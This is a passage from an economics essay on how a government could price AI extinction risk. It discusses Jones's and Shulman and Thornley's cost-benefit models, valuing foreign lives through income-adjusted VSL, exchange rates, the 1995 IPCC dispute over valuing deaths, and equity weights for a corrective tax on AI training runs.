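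AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's cost, which Shulman and Thornley add up to $319.6 billion and then round up to $400 billion. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, so the ratios are weak evidence about the return on AI safety alone.

Shulman and Thornley choose a cost-benefit test because they want a policy that a democratic government could adopt and keep. They expect voters to reject extreme sacrifices for people who may never be born, so they use a test based largely on what citizens will pay for their own safety. This argument is aimed at people who would give enormous weight to future generations, and it gives no reason to ignore foreigners. Shulman and Thornley call saving foreign lives morally important and point out that the social cost of carbon then in use included harm abroad. They leave foreign lives out of the calculation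 to show that the package passes the test without them, and they would add citizens' altruistic willingness to pay to the benefits.

### Disputes about the inputs

In his discussion of Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points to "huge uncertainty" about the parameters but argues that economists should not abandon an important problem for lack of data. Jones's 1 percent is lower than the median estimate in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. But the question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people lose control but stay alive. A tax on expected deaths should count only the risk of outcomes in which people die.

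In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question. The models' agreement with human researchers is weak evidence, because the models learned from text in which people discuss such estimates. The economist Joshua Gans takes a more hopeful view of superintelligent AI in *i think we will be ok*.

If the skeptics are right, Jones's conclusion can change completely. In a simplified version of his model, spending is worthwhile only if this product is greater than 1:

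**effectiveness × years until the risk arrives × value of the removable risk**

Effectiveness here is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, and the value of the removable risk is measured in years of income. At the main values, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if spending were five times less effective. In slides from July 2025, Jones shows that a risk ten times lower still justifies spending 1.8 percent of GDP if spending is ten times more effective. The arithmetic is correct, but a lower risk is no reason to expect spending to work better.

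Shulman and Thornley's estimate of effectiveness is also a judgment. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This explains what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points means but does not show that the package would achieve it. Still, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly one-thirtieth of the risk they assume for the decade, which seems a modest requirement for a $400 billion program.

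The argument for reducing pandemic risk is stronger because it does not depend on unprecedented events. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the US $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. No comparable AI disaster has occurred, so there is no past record from which to estimate a frequency.

A package can also pass the test when some of its parts would fail. Shulman and Thornley describe two hypothetical measures that would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens. Either one alone would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25 percentage points. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that society should not necessarily prevent every one of several catastrophes, even when preventing each on its own would be worth the cost. A government should therefore test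 each addition to its safety program by taking into account what it already funds.

### Why a spending test does not give a tax rate

If Shulman and Thornley's figures are right, the US government should fund the $400 billion package because it is worth $646 billion to Americans. Counting foreign lives would raise the benefit without changing that decision, but it would matter for a more expensive measure. Shulman and Thornley mention one that costs $1 trillion and also lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It costs more than it is worth to Americans, but they think it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

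A corrective tax has no such threshold because its rate, like that of a carbon tax, is proportional to the harm it counts. Including foreign deaths multiplies the tax by about 4 if the value placed on each death is adjusted for income, and by about 24 if every death is given the US value.

The value placed on the lives at stake affects Jones's optimal budget more than it affects a yes-or-no decision, but less than it affects a tax. When he triples the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million, optimal spending rises about 2.4 times, from 8.3 to 20.2 percent of GDP, whereas a tax would triple. Counting worldwide deaths in his equation gives a US budget of about 30 percent of GDP if the value of a life is adjusted for income and 48 percent if every life is given the US value, compared with 15.8 percent for American deaths alone. The budget grows more slowly than the harm because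 each extra dollar removes less risk than the last and leaves people with less to live on.

The effectiveness of safety spending also affects the budget and the tax differently. If safety research achieved nothing, the government should spend nothing on it, but a dangerous run would still cause the same expected harm, so the tax on it should stay the same. Similarly, Jones's budget can stay the same when the risk is ten times lower if spending is ten times more effective, but the tax on a run that adds a tenth of the risk should be a tenth as large.

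Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. His results do not give the rate for such a tax, because he works with the total risk over a period of years, and the rate of a corrective tax depends on the risk added by one more chip or training run. A rate chosen to fund the safety budget could be well above or below the harm expected from that added risk.

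A government that weighed all lives equally in its spending might fund some health programs in poor countries before AI safety, since those programs save a life for roughly $5,000. This is no reason to lower the tax on a developer, because the tax is for a danger the developer creates.

### Smaller countries

Counting only domestic deaths makes the case for action weaker in countries with fewer people, such as Australia, which has about 28 million. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, including the American VSL, the package would be worth about $55 billion to Australians, far below its $400 billion cost. With their most favorable inputs, it would be worth about $680 billion and would pass a cost-benefit test. The package passes for the United States with either set of inputs, but the result for Australia depends on the inputs that people dispute most.

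Jones's model can be applied to other countries in the same way, although he does not do so. If the VSL is proportional to income, people everywhere would give up the same share of income for safety, but that share buys less safety in a smaller economy. The product, which is 3 for the United States, falls below 1 in any economy less than a third the size. At Jones's main values, every country except the United States and China should therefore spend nothing if it acts alone.

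That conclusion is too pessimistic, because a small country may find cheap measures that work unusually well. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture given in May by the assistant minister Andrew Leigh, suggests that Australia specialize in a narrow field, such as biosecurity or the evaluation of AI systems. Leigh also warns that governments will free ride on one another. He offers no calculation for Australia. He says combining the VSL with the current global population implies a very large willingness to pay, but the percentages of GDP he cites are Jones's, which count only Americans.

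A domestic tax also gives developers a reason to move runs to countries with fewer people. A run with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction endangers the same people wherever the computers are, but a domestic tax would count 340 expected deaths in the United States and only 28 in Australia. If both countries used the same VSL, a developer could cut its tax by more than 90 percent by moving the run to Australia. Counting deaths worldwide, at the same value per life in both countries, would remove this incentive.

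### Estimates for the whole world

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) does put a dollar value on everyone's deaths. To place human extinction on the same graph as smaller AI accidents, it estimates the economic damage from extinction at $543.5 trillion, the midpoint of a range from $487 trillion to $600 trillion. The range draws on total world wealth and on a value of $50,000 per life from the American judge Richard Posner.

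The global estimate of $543.5 trillion implies a charge of about $540 million for a one-in-a-million risk. Counting only Americans at Jones's VSL of $10 million gives $3.4 billion, more than six times as much. A charge that counts everyone can thus be lower than a domestic one if it puts a low enough value on each life.

No estimate published in 2026 appears to put a monetary value on AI deaths worldwide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the usual formula for expected loss but gives no figure for the size of the loss, because people would first have to agree on what to count and how to value it.

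## Adjusting the value of a foreign life for income

Most countries have no reliable estimate of their own VSL, so analysts who count deaths abroad usually scale the American value by income. The VSL measures how much money people would give up for a small reduction in their risk of death, and poorer people have less to give up. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, put the US VSL at $9.4 million for 2015. At that value, an average American would pay $940, or 1.6 percent of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. In Malawi, $940 was more than four-fifths of a year's income, so hardly anyone there could afford to spend that much to avoid so small a risk.

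### The transfer formula

Analysts scale the value with one equation:

**VSL abroad = VSL at home × (income abroad ÷ income at home)^elasticity**

The exponent is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage change in the VSL for a 1 percent change in income. If the elasticity is 1, the VSL equals the same number of years' income in every country, about 160 using the United States as the baseline. Poorer people would give up a larger share of their income than richer people for the same reduction in risk if the elasticity is below 1, and a smaller share if it is above 1, perhaps because food and rent take most of what they earn.

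India's income per person in 2015 was $6,060, or 10.5 percent of the US figure of $57,900. With an elasticity of 1, India's VSL is 10.5 percent of $9.4 million, about $980,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, the multiplier is the square root of 0.105, or 0.32, which gives $3 million. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is 0.105 × 0.32, or 0.034, which gives $320,000. The same steps for Malawi produce a much wider range:

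| Country | Income per person | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi (low income) | $1,120 | $1.3 million | $180,000 | $25,000 |
| India (middle income) | $6,060 | $3.0 million | $980,000 | $320,000 |

An elasticity of 0.5 looks wrong for Malawi. It implies that an average Malawian would spend 12 percent of a year's income to avoid a risk, while an American would spend 1.6 percent to avoid the same risk. Choosing between 1 and 1.5 is harder, and the choice changes the value assigned to a Malawian life by a factor of seven.

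### Evidence on the elasticity

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 estimates of the VSL from 68 studies of wages and deaths at work. Of these, 763 came from the United States and 190 from 13 other countries. They measured how the estimates rose with workers' incomes, and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to drop results that look implausible. They found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and about 1.1 elsewhere (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 1.4).

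Publication bias appears to be severe outside the United States. The average published estimate was $15.6 million for foreign workers, compared with $13.0 million for American workers, although the foreign workers earned less. Viscusi and Masterman think researchers abroad treat US figures as a guide to what is believable. They therefore started from a US value of $9.6 million, based on a complete census of workplace deaths, and scaled it to 189 countries with an income elasticity of 1. The results range from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda, and average $107,000 in low-income countries. With the US elasticity of 0.52, the low-income average would be $931,000.

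These transferred values can differ greatly from the ones that foreign governments use. Viscusi and Masterman calculate $7.4 million for the United Kingdom, whose transport department used $2.3 million, and $10.3 million for Australia, which used $2.7 million. A US tax authority would get a different charge if it deferred to each government's own value instead of applying the formula.

The elasticity of 1.1 is also weak evidence about the poorest countries. Of the 13 foreign countries, only India and Pakistan were not high-income. Viscusi and Masterman's method gives each study its own baseline, so the elasticity comes from income differences within studies, usually within a single country, and not from comparing Indian workers with American ones. They found signs that the elasticity is higher at lower incomes. But applying an elasticity of 2 from the US income down would make the average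 VSL in low-income countries about $1,000. That is less than two years' income, which is far too low for adults with decades left to live.

Robinson and colleagues looked for direct evidence in 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found 26 usable studies from 15 countries, none of which was still low-income. Seventeen of the studies used surveys and nine used wages. Only ten of the 18 surveys in these studies tested whether people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk, and in four of those the amounts did not differ significantly. People who offer the same sum for any reduction have probably not understood the probabilities.

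Robinson and colleagues then dropped 12 of the 27 estimates as implausible, because the VSL was either less than 20 times income or a higher multiple of income than in the United States. The other 15 implied elasticities from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5. The screening ensured a mean above 1, because any estimate from a country poorer than the United States that passes the upper limit implies an elasticity above 1. Robinson and colleagues defend the upper limit as common sense, since poorer people are unlikely to give up a larger share of their income than Americans would. That may be right, but the figure of 1.5 then rests on an assumption as well as on data.

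They recommend that analysts calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL) in three ways. The preferred default adjusts the US value for income using an elasticity of 1.5, with a minimum of 20 times income, because a life should be worth at least an average adult's remaining lifetime earnings. The alternatives are 160 times income, which is the US ratio, and 100 times income, which comes from an older international review. For Malawi, the three methods give about $25,000, $180,000 and $110,000.

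Later work has moved the default elasticity back to 1. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), including Robinson, give an interim protocol for member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), which they say should not be cited as the WHO's recommended method. They start from a US value of $13.4 million for 2024 and use an elasticity of 1 for every country. As a check, they also try 1.5 for low-income countries and 1.2 for middle-income ones; the 1.2 is based on expert judgment. The values are in international dollars, each of which buys as much in any country as a dollar buys in the United States.

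| Income group | 2024, elasticity 1 | 2024, higher elasticities | 2035, elasticity 1 | 2100, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.36 million | $0.06 million | $0.45 million | $2.84 million |
| Lower-middle | $1.55 million | $1.02 million | $1.84 million | $7.47 million |
| Upper-middle | $3.82 million | $2.99 million | $4.33 million | $12.95 million |
| High | $10.29 million | $10.29 million | $11.85 million | $23.01 million |

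The largest body of evidence points the same way. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025), from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, draws on more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. Its chapter on income, *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, puts the elasticity at about 1.1 for the whole collection and between 1.16 and 2.14 for low- and middle-income countries alone. Another chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, settles on 1 and suggests also testing 1.5 for poorer countries.

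The choice of elasticity matters less if the analyst starts from a country closer in income. Tanzania's value, which the OECD scales from the average for low- and middle-income countries, falls from $240,000 to $127,000 when the elasticity rises from 1 to 1.5. Malawi's value falls by a factor of seven because it is scaled from the much richer United States. However, the average for low- and middle-income countries rests on fewer and weaker studies. For an AI charge, 1 is the most defensible central elasticity, with 1.5 giving a low estimate for the poorest countries.

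### Exchange rates and future growth

The Malawi and India calculations use incomes at purchasing power parity, which are adjusted for local prices. A sum of rupees buys more in India than it would in the United States after being exchanged for dollars. At market exchange rates, India's income per person in 2015 was $1,600 instead of $6,060 and Malawi's was $340 instead of $1,120, while the US figure hardly changes. With an elasticity of 1, switching to market rates cuts India's VSL from $980,000 to $270,000 and Malawi's from $180,000 to $57,000. With an elasticity of 1.5, India's falls from $320,000 to $45,000.

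A run that adds a one-in-a-million risk of extinction causes about 1,450 expected deaths in India. With an income elasticity of 1, those deaths add $1.4 billion to the charge at purchasing power parity and about $390 million at market rates. The earlier estimate that a global charge is about four times the domestic one depends on market rates. With the WHO protocol's values, the global charge would be nearly seven times the domestic one.

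Viscusi and Masterman use market exchange rates, mainly because the World Bank sorts countries into income groups that way. They report that purchasing power parity gives similar group averages, such as $127,000 instead of $107,000 for low-income countries. But $127,000 implies an average income of about $760, well below that of Malawi ($1,120), which was one of the poorest countries in the world. They probably re-sorted countries by the new incomes, which would keep the group averages steady while many countries moved up a group. For any particular country, the choice between market rates and purchasing power parity matters a great deal.

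Purchasing power parity better measures what people sacrifice for safety, since it reflects the food or medicine they would go without. Market exchange rates show how many dollars an Indian could offer an American developer to stop, or would need as compensation. A tax meant to reflect harm should therefore use purchasing power parity, while a fund that paid people abroad for bearing the risk would need market rates. National income per person, converted either way, is a rough guide to what the people in the studies earned. In the ten studies where Robinson and colleagues could compare individual and national income, average individual income ranged from 29 to 290 percent of national income per person.

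Assumptions about economic growth matter most for harms far in the future. In the WHO protocol's projections, a life in a high-income country is worth 29 times as much as one in a low-income country in 2024, but only 8 times as much in 2100, because poorer countries grow faster. This narrowing has a large effect on the total for a carbon tax, because emissions cause damage for centuries. It has little effect for an AI catastrophe in 2035, since the low-income value rises by only a quarter by then and the high-income value by 15 percent. But the projections assume that economic trends continue much as before, which may not hold in a world with AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

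A higher elasticity lowers the value of a Malawian life today but makes that value rise faster as Malawi's income grows. If income doubles, the VSL doubles with an elasticity of 1 and almost triples with 1.5. The evidence on changes over time is mixed. The OECD's chapter on income cites surveys in China in 2005 and 2016 that imply an elasticity of 3, though people there may have grown more concerned about safety for other reasons. Similar surveys five years apart in the Czech Republic imply an elasticity of 0.77.

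### How EPA valued deaths abroad

Two of the three damage models behind EPA's 2023 carbon estimates, GIVE and DSCIM, estimate deaths from climate change directly. Both start from a US VSL and scale it to each country in proportion to average income, which is an income elasticity of 1. The third model summarizes other researchers' estimates of total damage and has no separate value for a death.

According to a news report quoted by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of the method, one American death counts as much as about 9 deaths in India, 5 in Ukraine or 55 in Somalia, and a person in Qatar counts almost twice as much as an American. The Indian figure confirms that EPA compared incomes at purchasing power parity and used an elasticity of 1. On that basis, 2015 incomes give a ratio of 9.6, whereas an elasticity of 0.5 would give about 3 and 1.5 would give 30. EPA's earlier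 models had used market exchange rates, which would have made one American death count as much as 35 Indian ones.

Shimberg (2023), an undergraduate thesis on the new estimates, describes the income-adjusted VSL as a departure from EPA's past practice. In its domestic rules, EPA gives every American life the same value, so a death in Mississippi counts as much as one in Massachusetts, where incomes are far higher. EPA also had an alternative in the research behind DSCIM. According to Common Dreams' *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less*, a study of climate deaths by the economist Tamma Carleton reports results both with values adjusted for national income and with a single value based on the global average.

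### When someone else pays for the safety

The best argument for income-adjusted values concerns a poor country's decisions about its own money. Suppose Malawi's government could prevent one expected death by spending $1 million on safer roads. The project easily passes a cost-benefit test at the American value of $9.4 million per life but fails at the income-adjusted value of $180,000. But $1 million is the yearly income of about 900 Malawians, who might prefer clinics, seed or school fees, and some of that spending would save lives too. An official who used the American value would make citizens spend more on safety than they would choose to. Viscusi and Masterman accept that richer countries will therefore tend to regulate more strictly.

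Little and MacLennan (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #3* about decisions within one country, because the costs and benefits fall in the same economy. They advise a charity that chooses between countries to use the same value for a life everywhere, since scaling by income would direct its money away from places where risks may be highest and prevention cheapest. The OECD recommends national values even for policies that affect several countries, but would allow a common value in some cases, such as European Union rules or policies on climate change and air pollution.

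The reason for using a lower value in Malawi's road budget does not apply to a US tax on AI developers. The developer pays for the extra testing, and Malawians face at most any higher prices or delays for the AI services they use. If Congress valued a Malawian death at $9.4 million, Malawi would not have to give up a clinic.

A defender of income adjustment can reply that Malawians might prefer cash to extra testing. Suppose the testing would remove a one-in-a-million risk and cost the developer $1 for each person in danger. With an elasticity of 1, an average Malawian would accept the risk for about 6 cents at market exchange rates. If the developer paid her 50 cents instead of testing, she would be better off and the developer would save 50 cents. A tax based on the American value would make testing cheaper than this deal, because the developer would owe $9.40 for each person left at risk.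 A tax based on the lower value would leave room for the deal.

The reply works only if someone pays the foreigner who bears the risk. Unless Congress sends the revenue to the countries at risk, the lower value reduces the developer's tax without compensating anyone there. With such payments, an income-adjusted charge would be much easier to defend.

Most of the survey evidence also does not quite fit a tax on added risk, because it measures what people would pay for more safety. Robinson and colleagues admitted only surveys of this kind because most policies spend money to improve on the present and do not compensate people for damage. A developer that adds a risk is doing damage, so the relevant amount is what people would accept to bear it. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. In theory the two amounts should be close for very small risks, yet studies find large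 gaps that economists do not fully understand. A Malawian would probably still accept less than an American because a dollar matters more to her. Equity weights are meant to correct for this difference.

Income adjustment would also give developers an incentive to endanger people in poorer countries, if a catastrophe could kill many people in one region without killing everyone. Suppose a developer could test a dangerous system in either India or the United States, endangering the same number of people. Choosing India would cut its charge by about 90 percent if incomes are compared at purchasing power parity, and 97 percent at market exchange rates. An Indian government might reasonably accept such a test in exchange for something India wanted. It is much harder to justify an American law that sets the price of Indian lives and lets the United States keep the revenue.

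## Uniform values and equity weights

Governments argued over the monetary value of a foreign life in 1995, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second report. The report's chapter on the damage from global warming valued a death in the richest countries at $1.5 million and a death in poorer ones at as little as $100,000. Several governments demanded one value for every life. The two sides made conflicting claims about how a single value would change the total damage estimate, because there are two ways to set that value.

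### The 1995 dispute

The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the economists had based their figures on what people in each region were willing and able to pay to avoid a risk of death. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, pointed out that governments might conclude from the chapter that little action was worthwhile. It put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2 percent. David Pearce, the chapter's leading author and an economist at University College London, denied that he had written a blueprint for inaction.

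India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary. They wanted a common value for life, preferably the higher one. IPCC rules required the summary to match the chapter, and the economists would not change the chapter. David Pearce called the quarrel "scientific correctness versus political correctness".

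He also argued, in Times Higher Education, that the chapter merely reported how people value risks, which depends partly on their incomes, and that treating everyone equally would mean "allocating all our national income to life-saving". His fear makes some sense for a government that promises to spend up to $1.5 million to save any life, anywhere. About 50 million people were dying each year, and spending that much on each of them would have cost $75 trillion, more than twice the world's output. But a corrective tax charges a developer only for the deaths that its own run is expected to cause.

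That September, Meyer and Cooper (1995) published *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, which valued every life at $1.5 million and put the damage in 2050 at 12 to 130 percent of world output. The effect of equal life values is hard to separate from the paper's other changes, because it also allowed for more warming, added deaths from malaria and malnutrition, and priced lost land everywhere at rich-country rates.

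The final IPCC *Summary for Policymakers* reported no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and acknowledged that almost no research had valued lives in developing countries at the rich-country rate. According to the summary, valuing every life at a world average could leave total damage unchanged, though more of it would fall on developing countries. Using the rich-country rate for everyone would increase the total severalfold.

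This explains how the two sides could disagree about the arithmetic. David Pearce had said that averaging the values would barely change the chapter's conclusions. According to Times Higher Education, a draft of the summary said that equal values would have reversed them. Pearce's claim is plausible if the equal value is a world average, and the draft's claim is plausible if it is the rich-country value that the delegates preferred.

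### World average or home value

Valuing every death at the world average gives the same total as using separate values only if deaths are distributed across populations in the same proportions as people. Suppose two equally large populations have VSLs of $1.5 million and $100,000, which average $800,000. If half the deaths occur in each, the two methods give the same total. If nine in ten deaths occur in the poorer population, the separate values average only $240,000 per death, so using the world average more than triples the total. Because warming kills mostly people in poor countries, a global average value would raise the cost of deaths by as much as five times, according to an estimate cited in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). The estimate came from a 1997 paper by David Pearce, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, all economists from the disputed chapter.

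Extinction kills the same share of every population, so valuing every life at the population-weighted world average produces the same global charge as using income-adjusted values. In the two-country example, the average is $2.8 million per life, and the 1,000 expected deaths come to $2.8 billion with either method.

Using the world average lowers the value of a death at home to $2.8 million in the AI charge, although the same government would still use $10 million for a road-safety rule. Anthoff and Tol (2007), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, found this inconsistency in British and European carbon policy, which valued a European's health less when the threat was climate change than when it was air pollution. They concluded that governments acting as if they ruled the world "short-change the people they actually represent".

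Using the taxing country's own value for everyone avoids that problem, because a citizen's death counts for the same amount in every policy. It also raises the example's charge to $10 billion and makes the charge depend on which country imposes it. If India taxed a run at its own VSL for every death in the world, the developer would owe about 3 percent of what it would owe under a US tax at the American VSL, with incomes converted at market exchange rates. That difference would give a developer a strong reason to move. Countries that agreed to tax AI risk together would need a common value to prevent this, and they might accept a world average, though that average is hard to defend when a country acts alone.

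### Arguments for a uniform value

Meyer and Cooper argued from the equal worth of lives. If a theory such as willingness to pay assigns different values to people of different nationalities, they said, this only shows that the theory does not apply. Economists answer, correctly, that the VSL does not measure worth. But a tax based on the VSL affects a developer's incentives regardless of what the VSL measures. If the tax on endangering a Malawian is one-fiftieth of the tax on endangering an American, the developer has one-fiftieth as much incentive to protect the Malawian.

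A second argument for uniform values is that governments often apply them at home. US agencies use the same VSL for citizens in rich and poor states, and Anthoff and Tol note that countries commonly give foreign visitors the same health and safety protection as citizens. A visitor from Malawi crossing a street in Detroit is thus protected at the American value. It would be strange for her to count for about 2 percent as much in an AI charge once she flies home, since the run endangers her equally in both places.

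One reply is that citizens share a budget. Americans in Mississippi and Massachusetts pay into one Treasury, which can use taxes and benefits to compensate the group that a rule suits less well. Malawi and the United States share no treasury. But that also means nobody will compensate Malawians for a low value placed on their lives, so the lack of a shared treasury is at least as good an argument against income adjustment as for it.

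The third argument is that the people at risk never agreed to bear the risk. Meyer and Cooper drew on this when they argued that damage should be measured by what victims would accept as compensation, which their incomes do not limit, rather than by what they would pay to prevent it. They added that rich countries' consumption caused most of the damage, so rich-country rates of compensation were appropriate. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a few countries create most of the risk. However, the lack of consent supports a higher value but not a uniform one, because a Malawian would probably still accept less than an American.

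The most serious objection to a uniform value is that it may not reflect what poor people want money spent on. Suppose the charge leads a developer to delay a model by a year for testing, and clinics in Malawi would have used the model to diagnose tuberculosis for almost nothing. At the American value, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh a benefit that Malawians would rather have. As with Malawi's road budget, the objection applies only to the extent that the people being protected give something up for that protection.

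Anthoff and Tol's analysis supports dividing the cases this way. They distinguish a government that compensates foreigners for the damage it causes from a "good neighbour" that cannot compensate them but takes their loss of welfare into account. A government that pays compensation should use the victims' own, income-adjusted values, because that is what they would need to receive. A good neighbour should weight the damage for the victims' poverty, which under certain conditions amounts to valuing it at the home country's prices. An American AI tax whose revenue stayed in the Treasury would put the United States in the good neighbour's position.

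Uniform values for lives do not require uniform values for everything else. Fankhauser had valued a hectare of Chinese wetland at a tenth of one in a rich country, and Meyer and Cooper wanted the two to count equally. But Little and MacLennan would let lost wages and public spending vary with local conditions. An AI charge that included a catastrophe's damage to hospitals or harvests could reasonably let those values vary too.

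*The value of human life in global warming impacts*, a reply to Fankhauser and Tol, calls higher values for lives in wealthy countries "morally unacceptable to most of the world" and recommends a money value of zero for human life. A report on climate damage can follow this advice by listing deaths separately from dollars, but a value of zero would reduce a tax on expected deaths to zero.

### Broome's objection to willingness to pay

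In *How to value a person's life*, the philosopher Broome (2022) criticizes the method itself. He starts from the principle that a risk is bad in proportion to the chance of the harm, so a 1-in-10,000 risk of death should be one ten-thousandth as bad as death. But the compensation people demand rises faster than the risk, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. Broome compares using money to measure the badness of a risk to using a measuring rod that keeps changing length.

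Broome argues that people in poor countries would pay less for safety because money is more valuable to them, and that correcting for this removes or at least changes the lower priority that willingness to pay gives to saving their lives. Adding up willingness to pay without this correction treats a difference in the value of money as a difference in the value of lives.

Broome adds a logical objection to the usual sum. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the test of adding up everyone's gains and losses in money, so that each state of the world counts as better than the other. This is a problem for cost-benefit analysis in general. The objection about rich and poor applies however small the risk, but this one is less pressing for a charge on a one-in-a-million risk, which hardly alters anyone's wealth or the prices they face.

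Broome would begin with the wellbeing a person loses by dying rather than with money. That loss depends on how many more years she would have had and how good they would have been, so deaths would still not all count equally. People in poor countries are younger on average, so they would lose more years per person in an extinction, but those years might contain less wellbeing because of illness and poverty. Broome treats fairness as a separate consideration. In Broome's example, a health service with too little of a life-saving treatment would do the most good by treating people who are otherwise healthy, but it is unfair to deny treatment to others because their lives are already worse. The same unfairness is a reason not to discount a Malawian's death because she is poor.

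A tax authority cannot observe wellbeing directly. Broome accepts that willingness to pay contains useful information if analysts adjust it to reflect that money is worth more to some people than to others. Equity weights are the standard way to make this adjustment.

### How equity weights work

An equity weight multiplies a poorer person's loss because a dollar matters more to her. The usual formula is:

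**weight = (home income ÷ foreign income)^e**

The exponent *e* describes how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people grow richer. If *e* is 0, a dollar matters equally to everyone. If *e* is 1, a dollar matters twice as much to a person with half the income, and if *e* is 2, it matters four times as much. The formula assumes that losses are small, which suits a one-in-a-million risk.

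The income transfer formula already multiplies the home VSL by the inverse of this ratio, raised to the power *h*, the income elasticity of the VSL. Turning a fraction upside down changes the sign of its exponent, so multiplying the transferred VSL by the weight gives:

**weighted value abroad = VSL at home × (home income ÷ foreign income)^(e − h)**

If *e* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, the fraction becomes 1, and every life has the home value. If *e* is smaller than *h*, lives in poorer countries still count for less than lives at home, and if it is larger, they count for more. Anthoff and Tol prove the case in which both exponents are 1 and the weight uses the world's average income, which gives every life the world-average value. They note that the result depends on the two exponents being equal.

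The weighted values below start from the US VSL of $9.4 million for 2015 and incomes at purchasing power parity.

| Exponent of the weight (*e*) | India, *h* = 1 | India, *h* = 1.5 | Malawi, *h* = 1 | Malawi, *h* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weight) | $980,000 | $320,000 | $180,000 | $25,000 |
| 0.5 | $3.0 million | $980,000 | $1.3 million | $180,000 |
| 1 | $9.4 million | $3.0 million | $9.4 million | $1.3 million |
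| 1.5 | $29 million | $9.4 million | $68 million | $9.4 million |

The two exponents come from different evidence, so they will rarely be equal. Researchers estimate *h* from wages and surveys about risk. In *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007) explain that *e* can come from how people respond to financial risk, from tax codes or foreign aid, or from ethical argument. A legislator who believes that all lives have equal worth should write a uniform value into the law, because equity weights would produce one only by coincidence.

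Basic theory also suggests a limit on *e*. In the simplest model, money left behind is worth nothing to the person who dies. Her VSL is then the wellbeing she would lose by dying divided by the wellbeing she gets from one more dollar. Multiplying her VSL by the wellbeing she gets from one more dollar gives the wellbeing lost, which is what Broome wanted to measure. If richer people's lives contain at least as much wellbeing, the weighted value cannot be higher for the poor, so *e* cannot exceed *h*. The $68 million for a Malawian life therefore needs another justification, such as more years of life ahead or a decision to give priority to people who are worse off. Anthoff and colleagues accept that a society's aversion to inequality may differ from the rate at which money loses importance to an individual.

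Analysts can also correct for poverty twice, by applying an equity weight to a uniform VSL rather than the income-adjusted VSL it belongs on. If an official gave a Malawian life the American value and then applied a weight with an exponent of 1, that life would count for $486 million. Anthoff and colleagues cite the economist James Mirrlees for a similar general warning that prices for things nobody buys in a market may already reflect the distribution of income.

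The choice of reference income matters as much as the exponent. Using world-average income instead of home income changes every weight by the same factor. In the two-country example, where average income is 28 percent of home income, an exponent of 1 then values every life at $2.8 million instead of $10 million. If an analyst weights both costs and benefits, either reference leads to the same decisions. But a developer pays the tax in unweighted home-country dollars, so the choice of reference changes how much it pays. Anthoff and colleagues advise using the income of whoever is doing the cost-benefit analysis, so that weighted damage is comparable with costs there. For a US tax, that means US income.

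### Weights in official use

Anthoff and colleagues estimated how much equity weights raise the social cost of carbon. In their model, FUND, each life was worth 200 times local annual income, an income elasticity of 1, and their main equity weights also had an exponent of 1. With US income as the reference and no discounting of future wellbeing just because it comes later, the weights raised the estimates by a factor of 10 to 15. The results differed by a factor of about 100 depending on which region's income was the reference. Using national instead of regional incomes could more than double the estimates.

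The pattern did not hold when future wellbeing was discounted at 3 percent a year. Before weighting, FUND then showed a net gain from warming in all five scenarios for population and growth. The weights increased the gain in three scenarios, reduced it in a fourth and turned it into net damage in the fifth. An AI charge would be less erratic because extinction has no winners to offset the losers. A weight with an exponent of 1 would raise the global charge about sixfold at market exchange rates. The increase is smaller than for carbon partly because warming does disproportionate harm in the poorest regions.

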